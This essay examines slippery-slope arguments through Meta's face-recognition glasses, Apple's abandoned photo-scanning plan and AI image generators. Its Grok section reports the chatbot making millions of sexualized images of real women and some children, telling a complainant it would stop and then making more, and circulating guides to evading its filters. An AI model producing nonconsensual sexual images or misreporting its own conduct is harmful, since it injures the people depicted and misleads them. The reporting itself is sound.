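Google Glass, a pair of glasses with a camera and a small screen above one eye, reached its first users in 2013. People called its wearers "glassholes" and worried about secret photographs, and Google stopped selling it to consumers in 2015. But no law had forbidden Glass, so other companies were free to sell similar glasses. In September 2021 Facebook launched camera glasses with Ray-Ban.

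Two months later the company, by then called Meta, announced that it would shut down Facebook's face recognition system. The system compared faces in new photographs and videos with stored templates of users' faces, and Meta said it would delete the templates. The company was withdrawing a capability that many people had accepted.

Meta had strong legal reasons to stop using face recognition on Facebook. Facebook had already agreed to pay $650 million to users in Illinois, whose biometric privacy law lets individuals sue. Texas obtained $1.4 billion over Facebook's face recognition in July 2024, according to the National Law Review. Public dislike of the feature may also have mattered, but Meta's decision is better evidence that companies respond to expensive lawsuits than that they respond to changing norms.

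Meta's shutdown of Facebook's face recognition system was also incomplete. Hartzog et al. point out that Meta did not say what it would do with DeepFace, the algorithm behind the system, which it had trained on four million photographs of nearly 4,000 users. Nor did the shutdown remove the pictures that Clearview had copied from Facebook into its own database. People had posted those pictures to share with friends, which made a face search engine much cheaper to build.

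### The code in Meta's app

On 13 February 2026 the New York Times reported that Meta planned to add face recognition to its glasses, perhaps that year, which would let wearers identify people around them and see information about them. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2026), an American privacy group, asked the Federal Trade Commission and state authorities to block the plan. In March, Senator Markey's office (2026) published a letter to Meta citing reports that the company would launch the feature "at a moment of political distraction to avoid scrutiny". By May, more than 70 organizations had warned Meta of the danger to abuse victims, immigrants and protesters, according to EPIC's *Texas AG opens investigation into Meta glasses over privacy, biometric concerns* (2026).

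If those reports were right, they are evidence against normalization, because a company that thought people had got used to face recognition would have had little reason to wait until they were distracted.

On 4 June, WIRED magazine reported that code for the feature was already in Meta AI, the phone app that works with the glasses. Horne (2026), in *Meta's smart glasses face-recognition plans may be further along than you realize*, describes WIRED's findings that Meta called the feature NameTag internally and had added core parts of it as early as January, before the New York Times published its story. The feature seemed designed to identify people in view of the glasses' camera. Quintin (2026), who works for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, confirmed in *Move Fast, Surveil Things* that the code was there. EFF researchers analysed the app without running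 it.

Meta said that the feature "does not exist" and called its work "purely exploratory", according to Constantin (2026), in *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app*. The first statement can be true only if "feature" means a finished one that customers could use, because the code was on about 50 million phones. The second is harder to judge, because companies do put unfinished features in their apps and later drop them, but they don't usually distribute code this widely if they have no thought of using it.

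There is no evidence that Meta ever switched NameTag on for customers. Campbell (2026), in *Wired found code for an unreleased facial recognition feature*, cites a researcher who said the code was neither running nor sending biometric data. Quintin is right that Meta had "deployed" face recognition code, but readers could take this to mean that the glasses were already identifying people.

Meta removed the code a day after WIRED's report. EFF's *VICTORY* (2026) credits the public outcry, and the timing strongly supports that. But Meta could rebuild anything it had to destroy. In August the patent office published a Meta patent on using face recognition to pick out people at an event and assemble a highlight reel. *Meta Patents AI Glasses to Use Facial Recognition to Identify People* (Cox, 2026) gives the example of a dinner party. Companies usually file patents long before publication, so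 this one is better evidence of what Meta had in mind earlier than of its plans after June.

NameTag fits the cost-lowering slope well. Once millions of people had bought glasses with a camera and installed the app, Meta could add face recognition without selling them anything new. Even without NameTag, a wearer could photograph a stranger and upload the picture to PimEyes, a face-search website, but that takes time and some determination. NameTag would have required neither. Google and Apple also plan to sell AI glasses, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Glasses Create Biometric Gray Area for Privacy Enforcers* (2026), so a rival might add the feature if Meta does not.

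### What regulators have done since June

In September, Hamburg's data protection authority published a 53-page report on the Ray-Ban Meta glasses. The authority had taken the hardware apart and examined the app's stored data and network traffic, according to PPC Land (2026). Nicolaus (2026), in *Datenschutzbehörde sieht bei Meta Smart Glasses Risiko für heimliche Aufnahmen*, reports that the software contained several empty database tables with names such as "face_to_face_group". The authority concluded that the basic structure for face recognition was in place, but it found no proof that the glasses were recognizing anyone.

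Its other findings concern ordinary filming. A white light on the frame is supposed to warn people that the camera is on, but they often cannot see it outdoors and in sunshine. On the second-generation glasses, the light does not come on when a wearer asks the built-in AI about something in view. MLex's *Meta AI Glasses use will usually breach EU privacy rules* (2026) summarizes the legal conclusion that wearers may generally not record people outside their close family and friends, and that Meta will usually have no legal basis for training AI on such recordings.

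This is much stricter than the theory of nicks would predict, because the authority did not wait for someone to prove a concrete injury. But Hartzog et al. were writing mainly about the United States, and a finding that most filming is unlawful doesn't stop people from filming. German law also bans devices that look like everyday objects and are meant for secret recording, but by September the federal agency in charge of that law had seen no grounds to apply it to smart glasses.

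Other European bodies have since gone further, as Soares (2026) reports in *EU Privacy Overhaul Could Let Meta Use Smart Glasses Footage*. In October the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, said that makers cannot shift their legal duties onto wearers. In November the Dutch regulator advised consumers not to buy AI camera glasses for general use for now. Germany's federation of consumer organizations sued Ray-Ban. Dutch groups asked an Amsterdam court to halt sales of Meta's glasses and to bar Meta from training AI on recordings of people in the Netherlands. A ruling is due by 24 December.

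Most of these steps are about secret filming, which Meta's glasses made possible from the start. Critics who began with the danger of face recognition, or who disliked being on camera, now criticize the glasses' ability to film as well as face recognition.

However, the EU's member states also back changes to data protection law that would make it easier to train AI on personal data, including footage from glasses. People could still object, but in some circumstances companies could use the data anyway. Kleanthi Sardeli of the privacy group noyb told Soares that people have to know about a recording before they can object to it.

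Texas opened an investigation in May, before WIRED's report, into whether the glasses unlawfully record people or collect biometric data, and whether Meta has misled customers. Texas, Illinois and Washington have standalone biometric privacy laws, but much of the United States has none.

### Changed attitudes or better products?

Hartzog et al. treat the return of camera glasses as a sign that norms have shifted, because the new models drew "more hype than horror". Sales seem to support this view. Meta sold more than 7 million pairs in 2025, according to Techwalla's *New Meta Smart Glasses Expand to Oakley and Prada Amid Privacy Probe*.

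But the buyers are probably the people who mind least. *Ray-Ban Meta AI Glasses a Hit but Face Privacy Concerns* cites a 2024 Monash University survey of more than 1,000 Australians, in which owners thought the glasses improved their self-image and social ties while non-users feared for their privacy. In *Smart glasses*, the French data protection authority, CNIL, reports that 67% of the 2,128 adults it surveyed in January 2026 considered smart glasses a risk to privacy. These surveys show that many people still object, but without the same questions from 2013, they cannot show whether objections have weakened.

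Google Glass cost $1,500 and was easy to spot, whereas Meta's glasses look like ordinary Ray-Bans. Soares reports a study by the German campaign group HateAid, which found that 65% of adults could not confidently tell smart glasses from normal ones, and 61% did not recognize the light on the glasses as a sign that they were recording.

Better products explain the return of camera glasses more convincingly than changed attitudes do. The new glasses are better for the wearer partly because other people don't notice them. In 2013 bystanders could glare at someone wearing Google Glass or ask them to take it off. A person today may dislike hidden cameras just as much but say nothing, because they see only a pair of sunglasses. One step can still lead to another in this way, because people don't object to what they don't notice, even if their attitudes haven't changed.

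### The case for a total ban

Hartzog and Selinger want to ban all face recognition, including uses that seem harmless. In *Normalizing Facial Recognition Technology and The End of Obscurity*, Hartzog calls it the most dangerous surveillance tool ever invented. He argues that the software destroys obscurity, that familiar uses accustom people to losing it, and that the law does little to protect it.

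Hartzog et al. praise the design of Apple's Face ID, which unlocks a phone by checking its owner's face, because the phone encrypts the face data and keeps it on the device, so Apple does not build a database that others could search. They still count Face ID as a nick, since it accustoms people to having their faces scanned every day. Likewise, summer camps use face recognition to send parents pictures of their own children, and parents who are happy with that may find it harder to say why a school should not use it too.

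Hartzog et al. argue that consent forms and warrants would not solve the problem. Such rules allow companies and police to scan faces under certain conditions, and the more often faces are scanned under the rules, the more normal scanning becomes. Hartzog et al. think a ban would hold no matter how used to surveillance people became, but they admit that bans are inflexible and politically difficult.

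In 2026 Hartzog and Selinger defended their slippery-slope prediction as a soft form of determinism. They think that what a technology makes easy, together with human nature and incentives, makes some outcomes more likely than others without fixing the future. That position is reasonable, and Volokh's definition of a slippery slope requires no more. But an argument for banning harmless uses also needs some idea of how much each one adds to the danger. In *Privacy Nicks*, Hartzog et al. go well beyond soft determinism by describing Amazon's cashierless shopping as "inevitably desensitizing" an entire population.

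A total ban would rule out good uses. Face ID is convenient and keeps thieves out of people's phones, and glasses that recognized faces could tell a blind person which of their friends had just come into the room. Under the weighing rule from the first section, only the risk that Face ID adds counts against those benefits. Face ID does not supply the cameras or the database for mass identification, so any risk it adds would come mainly from changing attitudes, and there is little evidence that it changes them.

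Norms can also become stricter. G7 data protection authorities (2026) noted in June that some courts and exam rooms restrict smart glasses, and described this as part of a wider response. In October the optician chain Hans Anders stopped selling Ray-Ban Meta glasses in its Dutch and Belgian shops, and critics now call them "pervert glasses". Hartzog and Selinger could answer that this opposition may fade, as the anger over Google Glass did. But that anger drove Glass off the consumer market, and a delay of several years gives legislators time to act, even if they don't always use it.

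Meta announced the end of face recognition on Facebook, but just over four years later it was putting new face recognition code in another app. A company can voluntarily withdraw a capability and later bring it back if it changes its mind, which is a good reason to want a law.

That law need not cover every use. A ban on identifying people without their consent would have applied to Clearview and, if Meta had launched it as reported, to NameTag, but not to Face ID. Glasses that recognize only the wearer's friends are the hard case. They would need the same camera and much of the same software as glasses that recognize strangers, and the company could later add strangers' faces with an update. Hartzog and Selinger therefore have a good argument for banning even the friends-only version, unless its makers can build it so that nobody can add strangers later.

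## Apple's abandoned plan to scan photos on phones

In August 2021 Apple announced that iPhones would check photos for known images of child sexual abuse before uploading them to iCloud Photos, its online storage service. Few critics objected to finding such images, but many warned that governments would make Apple look for other things. Apple dropped the plan in December 2022 and later gave the risk of a slippery slope as one of its reasons. Here A is scanning for child abuse images, and B is scanning for whatever else a government wants to find.

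### How the system would have worked

Other companies already scanned their customers' photos on their own servers. Apple wanted the phone to do the comparison, so that it could find abuse images without examining everyone's pictures. Apple's *Expanded Protections for Children* (2021) describes the process:

1. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), an American clearinghouse, and other child-safety organizations supply fingerprints of known abuse images. Apple stores these on every phone in a form that nobody can read.
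2. Before a photo goes to iCloud, software called NeuralHash computes its fingerprint. Slightly cropping the photo or turning it black and white leaves the fingerprint unchanged.
3. The phone compares the fingerprint with the list, using a cryptographic method that hides the result from the phone's owner. It puts the result and a reduced copy of the photo into an encrypted "safety voucher", which it uploads with the photo.
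4. Apple cannot read any voucher until the account has enough matches. Each match supplies one share of a secret, and too few shares reveal nothing.
5. Apple's staff then look at the reduced copies of the matching photos. If they confirm the matches, they disable the account and report it to NCMEC, which works with the police.

After the first criticism, Apple said it expected to set the threshold at 30 matches and would use only fingerprints supplied by organizations in more than one country, according to ITPro's *Apple shifts stance on CSAM scanning following widespread criticism*. Apple would therefore have learned nothing from an account with 29 matches. A parent's own picture of a child in the bath should not match, because its fingerprint would not be on the list.

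Apple estimated the chance of wrongly flagging a given account at less than one in a trillion per year, but that estimate is hard to apply to deliberate attacks. Within 48 hours after NeuralHash's code was published, anonymous programmers had made images whose fingerprints matched those of quite different pictures. Apple planned to catch such fakes with a second, secret fingerprint check on its servers before any person looked at them.

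### The warning and Apple's promise

A fingerprint does not show what is in a picture, so the same software could search for a photo of a banned protest as easily as for an abuse image. On 19 August, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU, 2021) and about 90 other organizations warned Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, in a letter that governments would press the company to search for images of political protests, evidence of human rights abuses and even unflattering pictures of politicians. 9to5Mac (2021) gave the example of "Tank Man", a photograph censored in China that shows a man facing tanks near Tiananmen Square.

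In *Expanded Protections for Children Frequently Asked Questions* (2021), Apple said of its scanning system, "we will not accede to any government's request to expand it". Apple also pointed to the system's design, in which every iPhone in the world would carry the same list and an image could be added only if child-safety groups in two countries had submitted it independently.

That October, fourteen computer scientists, including several pioneers of modern cryptography, argued in *Bugs in our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) that Apple could abandon each of these safeguards under pressure. It could lower the threshold or accept a list from a single country. Two friendly governments, such as Russia and Belarus, could also submit the same images. Outsiders would struggle to notice, because they would need the abuse images to check the list, and publishing those images is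 illegal.

Their best evidence was Apple's own record. It had moved its Chinese customers' iCloud data to centres controlled by a state-owned company, and in September 2021 it removed an opposition voting app from its Russian store. Apple answered such doubts by pointing out, correctly, that it had refused earlier demands to weaken privacy. But it had given way to governments that could threaten its business in a large market, and those governments are the most likely to want a list of protest photos.

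### Delay, cancellation and reasons

Apple had already postponed the plan on 3 September 2021, six weeks before *Bugs in our Pockets* appeared. Apple said it needed more time to collect input and make improvements after feedback from customers, researchers and advocacy groups, according to PBS's *Apple delays plan to scan iPhones for child sex abuse images* (2021). Apple cancelled the plan in December 2022 and, as EFF noted, announced fully encrypted iCloud backups at the same time.

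In August 2023, Apple gave its fullest explanation for abandoning the plan, after Sarah Gardner of the Heat Initiative, a child-safety campaign, asked the company to honour it. Apple (2023) replied by asking how users could be sure that nobody had altered a tool built for one kind of surveillance to look for their politics or religion as well. Two years earlier, Apple had answered almost the same question by promising to refuse any demand to expand the scanning.

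The letter also gave reasons unrelated to the slippery slope. Scanning would create new openings for data thieves, and scanning systems elsewhere had led to accusations against parents who had shared ordinary pictures of their babies. Apple sells its phones partly on privacy, so the plan may also have been bad for business. The slippery-slope argument helped to stop the plan, but nobody outside Apple can tell whether it would have been enough on its own.

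### Cheaper searches for governments that already wanted them

The critics mostly feared that scanning would become cheaper and legally simpler. Abelson and colleagues point out that democracies protect people partly by making searches expensive. The average American wiretap cost $119,000 in 2020. Once a scanner is on a billion phones, searching all of them for one more picture costs almost nothing.

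The legal obstacle would shrink too. According to Abelson and colleagues, the EU, Australia and Britain already had laws that let them make companies redirect existing scanning systems. An order to add some fingerprints to a list requires much less of a company than an order to invent a scanner, so this is a good example of a legal-cost slope.

Some governments already wanted broader scanning, so attitudes did not have to change first. The EU had been pushing for scanning on people's devices since 2020, and its concerns included terrorism as well as child abuse. Apple's 2023 letter suggests that scanning one type of content "could create a desire" to search others, but some governments had that desire before Apple announced its plan.

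Apple's plan has two partial precedents. In 2009 China ordered computer makers to supply a program called Green Dam, which it presented as a pornography filter. The program also looked for phrases such as "Falun Gong", the name of a banned religious movement, and reported them to the authorities. This shows that a scanner can have a second purpose, but a government ordered Green Dam from the start, so it is weak evidence of what happens to a system that a company builds with safeguards. Facebook's image-matching software is closer to Apple's in method. By 2019 Facebook was sharing tools meant to find terrorist as well as child abuse imagery. The technique had spread to a second kind of content, although that content was still mostly illegal and on a company's own servers.

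### The nudity warnings

Apple announced a second feature, Communication Safety, on the same day and did release it. Software on a child's phone detects and blurs pictures containing nudity, and warns the child before they view or send one. It does not compare pictures with a list of known images, and Apple does not learn what the software finds.

The coalition also warned that the detector might flag art or health information, and that the planned alerts to parents of children under 13 could endanger a child with an abusive parent. New America's *A Technical Explainer on Apple’s Concerning Privacy Changes* said the alerts might reveal to parents that their child was gay. The coalition expected governments to demand alerts for other accounts and other kinds of content.

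| | As announced in 2021 | By August 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Who has it | Children whose parents switch it on | All child accounts by default, with a separate warning feature for other users |
| What it checks | Photos | Photos and videos |
| Where it works | Messages | Also AirDrop, FaceTime messages, the photo picker and contact pictures |
| Other companies' apps | No | Developers can add it |

So the feature did expand quickly, because a detector already on the phone takes little extra work to use in more places. But it still detected nudity and still reported nothing to Apple or the police. Apple had also dropped the automatic alerts to parents before the first release, which removed the most serious danger critics had identified. The expansion looks mostly beneficial, since a child has the same reason to want a warning in AirDrop as in Messages. However, Apple's letter gives no figures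 for mistaken warnings, and a teenager who has trouble opening medical pictures because of one is unlikely to write to Apple.

In December 2025 the British government said it wanted to make it impossible for children to take, share or view nude images on their phones. This goes well beyond a warning that a child can dismiss, and it is the closest thing so far to the government pressure that the coalition predicted. But it was only a stated aim, and it was still limited to nudity and children.

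### What the EU and Britain have asked for since

In 2022, while Apple's plan was on hold, the European Commission proposed a law against child sexual abuse that critics call Chat Control. It included scanning end-to-end encrypted messages, which normally only the sender and recipient can read. In November 2025 the member states dropped a general duty to scan from their version. Tsai (2025), in *EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate*, quotes a report that opponents still saw indirect pressure to scan, because this version would reward or penalize services based on whether they scanned "voluntarily".

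By June 2026 the EU's negotiators had provisionally agreed to exclude all encrypted content, according to anoni.net's *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026). An interim law adopted in July allows companies to voluntarily scan unencrypted messages until 3 April 2028, but expressly excludes encrypted ones.

The remaining dispute is about unencrypted messages. At least nine governments want to let companies search for known abuse images, new ones, and grooming, in which an adult approaches a child online for sexual purposes. The European Parliament would allow searches only for known images, and only among specific users with approval in advance. Breyer (2026) reports in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* that nearly 600 scientists have urged the EU to give up indiscriminate scanning. Reuter (2026) reported in *Zivilgesellschaft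 warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* that important points were still open on 2 December, six days before the negotiations were due to end.

The Commission asked for nearly everything at the start, and four years of negotiation have mostly narrowed its proposal, so this history does not look like a narrow search growing into a broad one. It does confirm that officials want to search for more than known images. Detecting grooming requires analysing what people write, which Apple's image fingerprinting could not have done.

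Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 lets the regulator, Ofcom, order messaging services to use approved technology to find child abuse material. Before the Act passed, ministers said Ofcom could issue such orders only where technically feasible. Early in 2025 the Home Office reportedly went further and secretly ordered Apple to provide access to encrypted iCloud backups. That February Apple stopped offering the fully encrypted option to new users in Britain instead of building a way to access the backups.

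The British order concerned access to stored data rather than scanning for particular images, but Apple's response is still relevant to its 2021 promise. Apple resisted a powerful government, which suggests that the promise was sincere. However, it could resist by withdrawing a feature, and its British customers lost that feature's protection anyway.

### What refusal cost

Gardner wrote that Apple's plan had promised to remove "millions of child sexual abuse images and videos" from iCloud. She argued that finding them also protects the privacy of the people shown, because each copy lets another stranger see their abuse. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British organization that traces such images, says that matching known images is effective and respects users' privacy.

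Two victims who sued as "Amy" and "Jessica" accused Apple of failing to limit the spread of abuse images on iCloud. They sought $32.8 billion on behalf of a larger group, according to Chawake's *Judge dismisses $32.8 billion iCloud CSAM lawsuit against Apple* (2026). In July 2026 Judge Noël Wise dismissed the case for good under Section 230, the American law that shields online services from liability for what their users post. BNN Bloomberg's *Judge dismisses lawsuit against Apple over alleged child sexual abuse material* (2026) reports that she found no existing law requiring companies to search for such images and said any remedy was up to lawmakers. She also said the victims "deserve better", according to Law360's *Apple Again Beats Suit Over CSAM Detection Failures*.

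West Virginia's attorney general filed a consumer-protection case against Apple in February 2026, claiming that the company's design choices shield abuse images from detection. The case is ongoing and went back to a state court in July (Dickerson, 2026, *W.Va. CSAM suit against Apple remanded back to state court*).

It is uncertain how much Apple's system would have achieved. Anyone could have avoided it by switching off iCloud Photos. Researchers cited by Abelson and colleagues made almost invisible changes that let 99.9% of the images they tested escape fingerprint matching. Apple's plan also covered only photos, when most abuse material was already video. But many offenders take no such precautions. Facebook reported more than 20 million suspected cases in 2020, even though its users could have known that it scanned. Apple's system would probably have found many offenders, so abandoning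 it was a real loss even if the critics were right about the risk.

### Why the cancellation does not prove the critics right

The 2023 letter is unusually good evidence that a warning helped to stop a first step, but it cannot show that the second step the critics predicted would have followed. Because Apple abandoned the plan, nobody saw what a government would have demanded of a working scanner or whether Apple would have kept its promise.

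Governments made their later demands without Apple's scanner in place, which is evidence that p0, the chance of wider scanning if Apple refused, was already substantial. But the case against the plan depends on how much higher p1, the chance if Apple went ahead, would have been, and the demands don't show that. It might have been a lot higher, because members of the European Parliament made protecting encryption a condition of discussing detection at all, and they would have found it harder to insist on this if supporters of scanning could have pointed to a billion iPhones that scanned photos before encrypting them.

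Apple's plan could also have had the opposite effect, because some governments might have accepted a narrow system with a threshold and human review, and pushed less for access to everything. If so, Apple's refusal deprived abuse victims of a useful tool without making anyone's messages safer, an example of the slippery slope inefficiency. A fairer test would need a company to introduce on-device scanning with similar safeguards in a country with independent courts, then publish every government request to widen the list.

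## Sexual content and images of real people in AI generators

Apple's scanner would have searched for copies of abuse images that child-safety groups already knew about. An AI image generator can turn an ordinary photo into a sexual one within seconds, and the new picture is not on any list of known images. The rules and filters of the company that runs the generator therefore largely determine what people can make.

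In this case, A is sexual content about imaginary adults, and B is sexualized images of real people who have not agreed to them. Two companies planned to allow more sexual content in 2025. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, let its chatbot Grok produce nudity, and around New Year 2026 people used Grok to make a huge number of sexualized images of real women and some children. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, promised erotica for adults but had not released it by September 2026.

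### From the "Spicy" setting to the photo editor

xAI started preparing for sexual content months before it offered any to the public. The Washington Post journalists Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, in *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, describe a waiver from spring 2025 in which the company asked the staff who train Grok to accept work with explicit material. xAI had previously told people to skip such material, so that the chatbot would not learn to make it. By the summer, someone working on the image generator understood that it was now fine to label AI-made nudes.

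Musk left his government job in May and pressed xAI to make Grok more popular, using a new measure called "user active seconds". In July the company released Ani, an anime-style companion that flirts with users. On 4 August it added Grok Imagine, which makes pictures and short videos and has a "Spicy" setting for nudity. Only paying customers could use Grok Imagine at first, but three days later it was free for everyone. xAI seemed to want Grok to be known as the "boundary-pushing AI tool", in the words of Tom's Guide's *Grok launches AI image generator with a NSFW 'spicy mode'*.

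Ten days after the launch, more than a dozen advocacy groups asked American authorities to investigate. Their letter, the Consumer Federation of America's *Urgent request for investigation into xAI’s “Grok Imagine”* (2025), contains an unusually specific slippery-slope argument. In a test on 11 August, xAI did not offer the Spicy setting for uploaded photos of real people. The groups called removing this limit "a small moderation choice that can be made at any moment" and warned that it would lead to a flood of nonconsensual fakes. They also objected to what the generator already allowed, because it could produce nude videos of people who looked like particular celebrities.

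Four and a half months later, on 29 December, X offered its users a feature for altering real photos, according to The Independent. X is the social network formerly called Twitter, which Musk also owns. Anyone with an account could ask Grok to change a stranger's picture, and many people did so in public replies to women who had posted photos of themselves. The groups were right that little would prevent abuse, though the damage came mainly from the photo editor rather than the Spicy video setting, where they had expected it.

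### Counting the images

Several groups tried to measure what followed. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, used AI to help sort a random sample of Grok's images. The New York Times (2026) made a more conservative estimate. For *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), the research group AI Forensics started collecting images a few days before the editing feature appeared. A doctoral researcher at Trinity College Dublin studied users' requests, and The Guardian published the results.

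| Who counted | Period | What they examined | What they found |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCDH | 29 December to 8 January | 20,000 of 4.6 million images | 65% sexualized, or about 3 million; about 23,000 seemed to show children |
| The New York Times | Nine days | About 4.4 million posts | At least 41%, or 1.8 million, were sexualized images of women |
| Bouchaud | 25 December to 1 January | 20,000 images | 53% showed people in minimal attire, 81% of them women |
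| Trinity College researcher | Around the New Year | About 500 posts | Nearly three-quarters asked for nonconsensual images of real women or minors |

The results are closer than they seem. If 81% of Bouchaud's 53% were women, about 43% of all the images showed women in minimal attire, close to the newspaper's 41%. CCDH's higher figure also includes men and children.

The estimate for children is less certain. CCDH's exact figure was 23,338, which implies that it found only about 101 sexualized images of children in its sample. Because of sampling error, the true number could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000, even if every image was sorted correctly. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) reports that 2% of its images showed people who looked 18 or younger, but this is a different measure because it includes 18-year-olds and non-sexual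 images. AI Forensics used Google's Gemini model to estimate ages.

None of the large counts measured consent. CCDH did not look at the prompts or the original photos, as Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* points out, so its three million could include invented people and users who edited pictures of themselves. The Trinity researcher read the requests, but 500 posts are too few to show how many of the three million were abusive. The detection company Copyleaks watched one stream of images on 31 December and saw roughly one nonconsensual sexualized image a minute, according to Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses*. CCDH's total averages about 190 sexualized images a minute, with or without consent. The number of nonconsensual images is unknown, but it was very probably at least in the hundreds of thousands.

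### What xAI said and changed

*Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 3 January 2026) quoted an admission of "lapses in safeguards" from Grok's account. Musk said that he was not aware of any naked images of minors, that Grok obeys the law of each country, and that "adversarial hacking" of prompts sometimes makes it do something unexpected. But people were using the feature by typing ordinary requests, so "adversarial hacking" is a poor description.

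On 9 January X limited image editing to paying users, which critics described as charging for abuse. Futurism noted that Grok's website still produced explicit images for free. On 14 January X said it would stop people from making images of real people in bikinis or underwear "in jurisdictions where such content is illegal", and xAI promised the same for the Grok app. Siddiqui and colleagues found that Americans could still make such images in the app afterwards. According to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, 29% of the sexualized images of children in CCDH's sample were still on X a day after the announcement.

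xAI kept A throughout. Musk said that, for Americans who switch on adult settings, Grok should allow "upper body nudity of imaginary adult humans", as an R-rated film would. This is a clear distinction between A and B, but the company did not enforce it well. In June, WIRED found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's website, and guides to getting round the restrictions were circulating openly, as reported in Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026).

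During the scandal, between 1 and 19 January, average daily downloads of Grok were 72% higher than in the same part of December, and Musk boasted about its place in the app charts. But SpaceX, which bought xAI in February, later told investors that legal risks connected with Grok could cost more than €460 million.

### Investigations and new laws

The British regulator Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and a week later opened a formal investigation into whether X had done enough to prevent the images from spreading and to take them down. In February, Ofcom (2026) explained why it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the separate Grok app. The Online Safety Act covers a chatbot only if people can share its output with other users, if it searches the web, or if it can produce pornography. Even then, the Act does not cover everything the chatbot makes, and for pornography it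 mainly requires age checks.

Parliament had already closed part of this gap. Since 6 February 2026 it has been a crime in Britain to create an intimate image of an adult without consent, or to ask for one. Sharing such images was already illegal, as was any sexual image of a child. The new offence applies to the user but does not require the developer to build a safer generator. In September, Ofcom told technology companies they had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of intimate images and deepfakes.

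By mid-October Ofcom was deciding whether X had broken the law, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). Ofcom had found that some unverified users could see pornography. X then changed its age checks, so Ofcom narrowed the investigation to illegal content and complaints, and after nine months it had not penalized X.

The European Commission opened its own investigation on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess the risks their services create. The investigation was still open in December. The legal scholar Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, found that none of the three annual risk reports X had produced mentioned Grok. One report classed the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item". She doubts that Europe needs new rules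 as much as it needs to enforce its existing ones.

On 2 December 2026, the EU's AI Act began to prohibit AI systems that produce realistic images of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without explicit consent. It also prohibits systems that produce child abuse material. Companies can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover, according to Faisal (2026) in *EU Bans AI 'Nudify' Apps and Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes From December 2*. Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, explains that developers have to include adequate safeguards, such as abuse detection, before they put a system on the market.

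This wording may miss much of what happened on X. Many of Grok's images showed women in bikinis, and a bikini picture does not obviously show intimate parts or explicit activity. The ban also has to be enforced against companies that ignore it. A day after it took effect, nine of the ten most popular "nudification" sites were still available in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026).

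Such sites did not depend on Grok. For *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026), researchers searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They report that one in six of the women is "depicted in or associated with" deepfake pornography. "Associated" is broad enough to include search results for pages that no longer exist, and the researchers found live manipulated images of eight members, all women. They conclude that most of the harm is on small sites, often outside Europe, to which the EU's strictest platform rules do not apply.

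In the United States, the Take It Down Act of 2025 made it a federal crime to publish intimate images of someone without consent, including AI-made ones. Since May 2026, platforms have had to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. Britain has adopted the same time limit, but the EU has no fixed deadline. California's attorney general opened an investigation of xAI in January, and the writer Ashley St. Clair, who has a child with Musk, sued the company the same month. According to PBS's *Musk's Grok AI faces more scrutiny after generating sexual deepfake images*, she says Grok replied to her complaint that it would stop making such images of her, then made more. Other plaintiffs accuse xAI of leaving out safeguards that are standard in the industry. Courts have not yet settled how far a developer is responsible for what its users ask for.

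Governments responded in the opposite way to what one would expect from normalization. After millions of people had seen the images, officials in at least eight countries opened investigations, and the EU banned a kind of AI system it had not originally prohibited.

### OpenAI's rules and its postponed adult mode

OpenAI publishes rules for how its models should behave in a document called the Model Spec. In the first version, from May 2024, it instructed models not to produce erotica, but added that it was exploring whether it could responsibly offer such content "in age-appropriate contexts". The February 2025 version classed erotica as sensitive content, which models could produce only in certain contexts, such as medicine or history, and prohibited sexual content involving minors in every context. OpenAI wrote that many users wanted a "grown-up mode", and that it was looking for a way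 to provide one while keeping a firm ban on sexual deepfakes. It had therefore committed to that ban in writing before it permitted the new mode.

In March 2025 OpenAI relaxed its rules on images. Its previous generator, DALL-E 3, refused to draw public figures requested by name. The new one in ChatGPT would draw adult public figures unless they opted out, although OpenAI kept stricter limits on nudity in images of real people. Joanne Jang, who led its work on model behaviour, described a move from blanket refusals to "a more precise approach focused on preventing real-world harm". She also wanted the rules to treat everyone equally, rather than have OpenAI decide who was important enough to protect.

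In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would offer erotica to verified adults from December, as part of a principle to "treat adult users like adults". He wrote that OpenAI had made ChatGPT restrictive out of concern for users' mental health and now had better tools for addressing that concern. When people objected, he replied that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world" and, like Musk, mentioned R-rated films.

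OpenAI moved the launch from December to early 2026 and then postponed it again. By 6 September, the company had not cancelled it but had set no release date, according to A Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026). ChatGPT would still discuss sexual health and relationships but could refuse to write explicit material. A Crítica attributes the delay mainly to the difficulty of telling adults from teenagers. It also mentions differences between national laws, the risk that users become emotionally dependent on a chatbot, deepfakes, and other work that OpenAI considered more urgent.

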